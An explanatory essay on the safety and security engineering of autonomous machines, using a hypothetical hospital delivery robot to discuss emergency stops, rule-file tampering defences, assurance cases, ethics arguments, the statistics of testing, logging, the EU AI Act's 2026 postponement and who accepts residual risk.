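An emergency stop should be easy to use, which also makes it an easy way to disable the machine. If the hospital robot's stop button required a password, a visitor could not use it to save someone trapped under the wheels. If anyone on the network could stop every robot at once, an attacker could halt all the hospital's deliveries.

The hospital can use separate controls for stopping one robot and stopping the whole fleet. The button on each robot needs no password, but it stops only that robot, and the person pressing it has to be next to it. The fleet command requires identification and sends the robots to the side of the corridor instead of cutting their power where they are. It is less reliable in an emergency because someone may forget a password, so it should not be the only way to protect people from the wheels.

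For some machines, stopping is itself dangerous. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) warns that cutting power to a four-legged robot on stairs can make it fall. Anyone who can trigger a stop, including by making the robot wrongly detect an attack, can therefore use this safeguard to cause a fall.

Other measures conflict too. When the hospital robot cannot continue, one of its fallbacks is to unlock the blood for any member of staff. This protects the patient in the theatre but also gives a thief a reason to block the robot. *Bridging Safety and Security* describes an existing method that compares safety and security measures in pairs to find such conflicts automatically. People still have to decide which measure takes priority. A badge reader on the robot's compartment might be enough, provided it works when the network is down.

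### How serious is the threat in 2026?

By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) also gives another tracker's count of 97,664, up from 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded security flaws, a share that Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) describes as stable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers exploited a similar share of flaws found with AI in the first half of the year, 14 of 1,061 (1.3%). But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

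Even if each software flaw is unlikely to be exploited, the risk to a machine can add up across many flaws. Suppose researchers publish 100 flaws in a year that affect the hospital robot's software, each with an independent 1.4% chance of exploitation. The chance that attackers exploit at least one of them somewhere is about 76%. They may never use it against this hospital, and other barriers may stop them, but the hospital should not treat 1.4% as its own level of risk.

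Clubic reports that saboteurs attacked the refrigeration of about 700 French supermarkets, and that France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Investigators found Dixell controllers among the compromised equipment. VulnCheck published flaws in one of these controllers, and its decoy systems recorded the first attempt to exploit them within 1 hour and 40 minutes. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for that controller in March.

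Fixing flaws quickly is valuable, but each fix has to wait until the planner and checker have been retested together. The hospital can reduce the risk during this wait by keeping the robots off the open internet, so attackers can reach fewer flaws. CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs* reports that the TUG robots did not need to be connected to the open internet, but some hospitals had connected them.

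### The hospital robot's rule file

Suppose the hospital robot stores its ethical rules in one file, and an attacker replaces it. The table shows four possible changes and the barriers that remain if the planner accepts the new file.

| Rule | Attacker's version | What still protects people |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 30 cm from a person on the floor | Keep 0 cm | The checker has its own copy of the limit, on separate hardware |
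| Call staff within ten seconds | Never call | The checker's heat sensor and radio, and the call button on the robot's side |
| Send images only to the control room | Send them anywhere | The hospital's network blocks other destinations |
| People with staff badges count as staff | Any adult counts as staff | The call button, if a visitor presses it |

The robot can make all four changes harder by checking each new file before using it:

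1. It verifies two signatures, one from the manufacturer and one from the hospital's safety team, and rejects old versions.
2. The checker compares the numbers with its own limits, such as a minimum distance of 30 centimetres and a maximum of ten seconds before calling staff.
3. If either check fails, the robot returns to its approved backup copy and alerts the control room. Changing the backup requires someone to flip a switch inside the robot.
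4. The robot keeps working under the backup rules while staff investigate. If it stopped instead, anyone who could send it a bad file could put it out of service.

An attacker must steal both keys to pass the first check, and even then the second check catches the zero distance and the missing call. The new definition of "staff" could get through, because it contains no number to compare with a limit.

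The hospital's weekly staged emergency could reveal this change if one of the scenarios includes a visitor kneeling beside the person on the floor. The robot finds a real person on the floor about once every five weeks, so running that scenario every week would have a good chance of revealing the problem before it affects a patient.

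## Showing that the safeguards are enough

The hospital robot now has a planner, a separate checker, a heat sensor, several fallback states and a control room. Before it carries any blood, someone has to decide whether all this is enough. An **assurance case** sets out the reasons for that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. The best-known kind is the safety case, which Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, according to *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022).

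### A short case for the hospital robot

The case starts from a **claim**, such as "the robot is acceptable for carrying urgent blood along this corridor by day, while the control room is staffed". The team breaks it into smaller claims, supports each with **evidence**, and writes down the **assumptions** that the evidence depends on. The results below are invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
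|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it touches a person on the floor | A proof of the braking check; brake tests with a full load | The floor is dry |
| It calls staff to at least 99 in 100 people on the floor | 300 staged trials without a miss | Real patients look much like the volunteers |
| Only the control room sees its images, for one minute unless staff ask for more | Network records; a test of the timer | Visitors cannot see the control room's screens |
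| The blood arrives within five minutes, or a porter collects it | Three months of delivery records | A porter is free |

The **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claims. For example, the case needs both the proof, which shows that the braking check follows its formula, and the brake tests, which show that the formula contains the right number for the brakes. The argument must also explain why the four smaller claims together establish the main one. Here they do so because they cover every serious hazard the team found, so the case depends on how well the team searched for hazards.

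Later information can overturn any of this. If the cleaners start mopping at midday, the first assumption no longer holds. The hospital would also need a new case to use the robot at night, because the claim covers only daytime use.

### Stating an ethical position

Menon and Alexander extend the safety case to ethics. They adapt four principles from a British defence standard, which ask developers of an autonomous vehicle to do the following:

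1. State their ethical requirements clearly and without contradictions.
2. Preserve the intent of those requirements as they turn them into detailed design decisions.
3. Show that the finished vehicle meets the requirements.
4. Keep the vehicle safe, and look for new behaviour that conflicts with the requirements, for instance because the software has learned or the roads have changed.

A "risk profile", a policy on which risks to reduce first, links ethics to engineering. Suppose the developers believe the car should above all avoid harming children. They adopt a profile that puts risks to children first, then choose sensors that better distinguish children from adults. The assurance case records each step, so an outsider can trace the choice of sensors back to the ethical position.

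The position can be self-interested. Developers might want fewer accidents only to protect their reputation, and so choose a steady driving style that prevents common minor collisions but occasionally fails to respond to an object. Menon and Alexander deliberately let developers record such motives, because the people affected should know about them. The developers must still show that the car's behaviour fits the legal, social and ethical norms where it drives.

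One of the paper's examples shows how easily the intent can get lost in the second step. The paper matches developers who care about the environment with a "time-critical" profile, which puts immediate harms first. But the suggested design uses a fuel that may irritate people's lungs now to avoid environmental damage later, which reverses that priority. A reviewer could catch this by comparing the profile with the design, which is an advantage of the method.

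### An argument from four principles

Porter and colleagues go further and specify what an acceptable position looks like. In their pattern, using a system is ethically acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. They build the argument on four principles from biomedical ethics:

- **Beneficence:** the system benefits the people it affects.
- **Non-maleficence:** it does them no unjustified harm.
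- **Respect for autonomy:** it leaves them appropriate control over their own lives.
- **Justice:** it distributes benefits, risks and limits on autonomy fairly.

A supporting principle, transparency, requires enough information for others to check the rest.

The team first lists the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy for each group, then uses these lists to judge whether the system is just. No group may bear only risk. Groups that bear risk for very little benefit must get more benefit or some other compensation, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly limited. The team next checks that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups repeatedly check their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts against one another, adjusting the plan until everyone can endorse it.

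The patient in the theatre gains the most from the hospital robot. A person on the floor bears risk but may also gain if the robot finds people sooner than passing staff would. Porters could lose work and get nothing in return, so the hospital would owe them something, such as retraining.

The same reasoning can help before anyone has designed a vehicle. *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable* (McDermid, Burton and Porter, 2023) describes a hypothetical city replacing 50 diesel buses with autonomous electric vehicles. Its planners consider people who would rather travel alone for safety, large families who want to stay together, and parents with pushchairs. A fleet of very small vehicles would suit the lone travellers but split up the families, a conflict that is much cheaper to discover before the city buys the fleet.

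The two approaches differ when a company puts its passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians'. Under Menon and Alexander's template, the company has to state this priority, show that it fits local norms and trace it into the design. Under the pattern by Porter and colleagues, it also has to show that pedestrians could not reasonably reject the arrangement. If pedestrians bear risk without any benefit, the company must change the plan or keep the cars off the road.

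This protection is stronger but harder to apply. People can disagree about what is reasonable, and Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure psychological harm or limits on autonomy. They illustrate the pattern with an imaginary robotaxi service, and Menon and Alexander also leave a working case study for later. A hospital could use both approaches. It would use the four principles to choose its position, then trace that position into the robot's design.

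### How long failure-free testing takes

The second row of the hospital's table relies on 300 trials without a miss. Suppose the robot fails each trial with probability $p$. The chance that it passes $n$ independent trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, the team needs enough trials that a robot with that rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

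$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} .$$

Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a miss. The hospital had estimated that the planner and the heat-sensing checker would both miss 1 person in 430. If that is right, the robot has only about an even chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. Even if it does, the trials support only a rate below 1 in 100. A rate of 1 in 100 corresponds to one serious harm every 40 years, compared with one every 170 years under the hospital's estimate. A single miss would raise the number of trials needed to about 475.

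The trials must also resemble real use, so they should include people tangled in bedding.

For rarer failures, testing would take impractically long. Meeting a target of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one robot about 342,000 years, or a thousand robots running the same version of the software about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). Their example is a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single unit would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

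They also considered whether engineers could test a program, fix each bug and predict the final failure rate from the trend. For one program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 17 bugs to reach a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Finding the last of them would take about 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in service and the tests ran 1,000 times faster.

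### Why redundancy does not shorten the test

How much redundancy improves safety depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose three versions of a program vote once a second, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million inputs, a rate that a team can test for. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

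The team would therefore have to show that joint failures are rare, which again takes an extremely long test. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. If the team tested for 100 years, it would probably see no joint failure. It might then conclude that the versions were independent and overstate the system's reliability about a thousandfold.

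A mathematical model of shared failures does not help either, because somebody would have to check that it still applies at such low failure rates. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's cannot show that extremely reliable programs fail independently, though they can show that fairly unreliable ones do not.

Butler and Finelli argue that a test of practical length could not demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Redundant software might still be extremely reliable, and redundancy can be well worth having. They see two unappealing options, which are to accept a less demanding target or to stop trying to establish the rate by experiment. The hospital can take the first option for some claims, since 300 staged trials are feasible, but it needs other kinds of evidence for the rarest failures.

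### Evidence beyond counting failures

**Proof** can cover every input, but only for the property and conditions it states. The proof for the braking check, for example, assumes a dry floor.

Simulation removes much of the time problem. If 10,000 computers each simulated a corridor at 1,000 times real speed, they would complete 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. The result would be strong evidence about the simulated corridor, but if the simulator has no thick blankets, running it for longer won't reveal that they hide people from the heat sensor. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures and comparing two versions of the software than for showing that the real-world failure rate is tiny.

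**Fault injection** means causing faults on purpose to see whether the barriers respond. It can greatly shorten testing because the team does not have to wait for rare faults. Suppose engineers disable the robot's camera 300 times in varied situations, and the robot reaches a suitable fallback state every time. They can be 95% confident that it mishandles fewer than 1 in 100 such faults. If maintenance records show one camera failure every 10,000 hours, the robot should mishandle a camera failure less than once in a million hours. Showing this through ordinary operation would take about 3 million hours.

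That figure covers only the kind of fault the engineers injected. They could also make the planner decide badly, for instance by having it treat a dummy as laundry. This would test whether the checker can catch a mistake when no part has broken, as in the Cruise accident.

**Field data** comes from real use, but it arrives slowly and can go out of date. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower rate. At Waymo's 2025 rate of two million miles a week, that would take almost three years, and the company would almost certainly change the software many times before then. Counting only crashes can also hide a fault. Waymo's software made its cars pass stopped school buses, but the company knew of no collisions linked to it.

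### Logs that let investigators reconstruct a decision

Field data is much more useful if investigators can find out why the machine acted as it did. For each important decision, the hospital robot's log should contain:

- the time and the raw sensor readings;
- what the planner took each object to be;
- the action it proposed, and whether the checker accepted it;
- the versions of the software and rules in use;
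- any messages to and from the control room.

The raw readings matter because the planner may misinterpret them. If it mistakes a person for laundry, a log of its conclusions will not show that a person was there. The messages matter too. In the Waymo school-bus incident of 12 January, the car moved because the remote assistant gave a wrong answer, which a log of the car's movements alone would not have included.

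Porter and colleagues want records of human decisions as well. If a robotaxi fleet repeatedly fails to hand over control to a remote operator in certain places, investigators may need to know why the developers added or changed particular training data, which they cannot learn from the car's log.

Detailed logs conflict with privacy. The hospital may want to delete images of patients within an hour, but an investigation could start weeks later. The hospital could keep the laser and heat readings for longer, since they show less of a patient's body, and store images from suspected incidents where only investigators can open them. The checker should write its own log on separate hardware, so that a fault in the planner or an attack on it cannot erase both logs.

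### What the law asks in late 2026

Many governments have responded to AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, points out that the European Union chose binding rules instead. The resulting AI Act places these duties, among others, on the providers of "high-risk" systems:

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the system's life until the remaining risk is acceptable |
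| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it automatically logs events |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override it, and stop it safely |
| 15, robustness | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults |

Article 15 adds that providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Redundancy is therefore one permitted way to meet the duty, and the Act does not specify how many barriers are enough or how independent they must be.

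None of these four duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A company that already sells a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same design without meeting them, unless it changes the design significantly. This exemption could discourage companies from adding a barrier to an old product.

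The hospital robot would probably count as machinery, which the 2026 regulation removes from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027, as Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* explains.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the change because AI increasingly does the job of mechanical guards, and workers can die if it fails. Under the regulation, the new requirements must give a consistent level of protection, but nobody can judge whether they do until the Commission has written them. A particular concern for the hospital robot is whether health and safety rules will also protect a patient's dignity, which Article 9 covers through fundamental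 rights.

The EU also regulates road vehicles mainly through separate laws. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. As of 2025, the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

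This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. It could also cover choices made before an emergency, such as the Waymo car's speed near the school in Santa Monica. But it does not replace separate estimates of the risk to pedestrians, cyclists and passengers.

### Does an assurance case only defend a decision already made?

The people who write an assurance case usually want to deploy the system. They start from the claim that the system is acceptable and look for supporting evidence, so they may never look hard for evidence against it. A neat diagram can then increase everyone's confidence in the system without improving its safety.

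In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

A good case also records the reasons it might be wrong, which engineers call **defeaters**. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. One defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up.

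Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up a standard card for recording such doubts. A card for the hospital robot might record that a nurse doubted the 300 staged trials because none of them used a heated blanket, which could hide a person's shape from the heat sensor. It would also list the date, the software version, the claim in doubt and the harm that could follow. The engineers would then add their response, such as running 50 more trials, and any remaining risk. They would also note what should reopen the question, such as a new type of blanket. They would keep the card even if they rejected the doubt, so that a later reviewer could disagree.

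The cards do not remove the bias by themselves. Gohar and colleagues warn that poorly documented doubts make an audit easier to game, but a company could also game one by filling many well-documented cards with doubts it knows it can answer. The researchers tried the format on two systems and left wider testing and user studies for later, so there is little evidence yet that it improves reviews.

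AI can produce more doubts with little effort. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 doubts that an AI system generated about two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Each doubt should identify a flaw, the part of the case it affects and the reason it matters. Generated doubts could help a small team that has run out of ideas, but people still have to judge which ones are serious, and a long list of weak doubts may make a serious one harder to find.

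The hospital therefore needs outside reviewers who gain nothing from approval, including former patients and an engineer from another organisation. It should give them the logs and failed tests as well as the finished case. They also need the power to delay deployment, because if they can only comment, the robot may start work even after they find a fatal flaw. If no one's doubts have ever changed the design, the hospital should suspect that the review is a formality.

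### Who may accept the remaining risk?

Even after a good review, some risk remains, and someone has to accept it on behalf of people who never agreed to it. The person on the hospital floor may be unconscious, and a visitor may not know the robot exists.

The manufacturer is a poor choice. Menon and Alexander point out that a self-driving car's developer could take responsibility for nearly all the risk from the car's driving decisions without being exposed to that risk. The manufacturer also profits from deployment. The hospital is a better choice because it has duties to its patients, but it also has a financial interest if the robot saves it money.

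Porter and colleagues suggest that where people cannot give informed consent, trusted and trustworthy regulators may give it for them. This is practical because a city cannot ask every pedestrian before each car sets off. Regulators also have legal authority and can look at evidence from more than one company. But they can be wrong, and people may trust them more than they deserve. For example, Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds followed official guidance.

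A regulator's approval is easier to defend if representatives of the people at risk took part in the decision. Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep powerful parties from dominating the discussion. Representatives can object, ask for changes and make the decision-makers answer in public, but they cannot consent in the way a patient consents to an operation.

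It is also unclear who else should be included. Porter and colleagues ask whether to include the miners who supply a machine's raw materials and the future generations who will live with its environmental effects. A hospital cannot consult people who have not been born, but it can record why it left them out.

In a reasonable arrangement for the hospital robot, the hospital's board would approve a specific use, within limits set by the regulator, after an independent review involving former patients and porters. The board would publish the risks that remain for each group and name the person responsible for the decision. Its approval would lapse after a year, or sooner if an update changed how the robot treats someone on the floor. If the review found that a group bore any risk and gained nothing, the board would have to change the plan before approving it.
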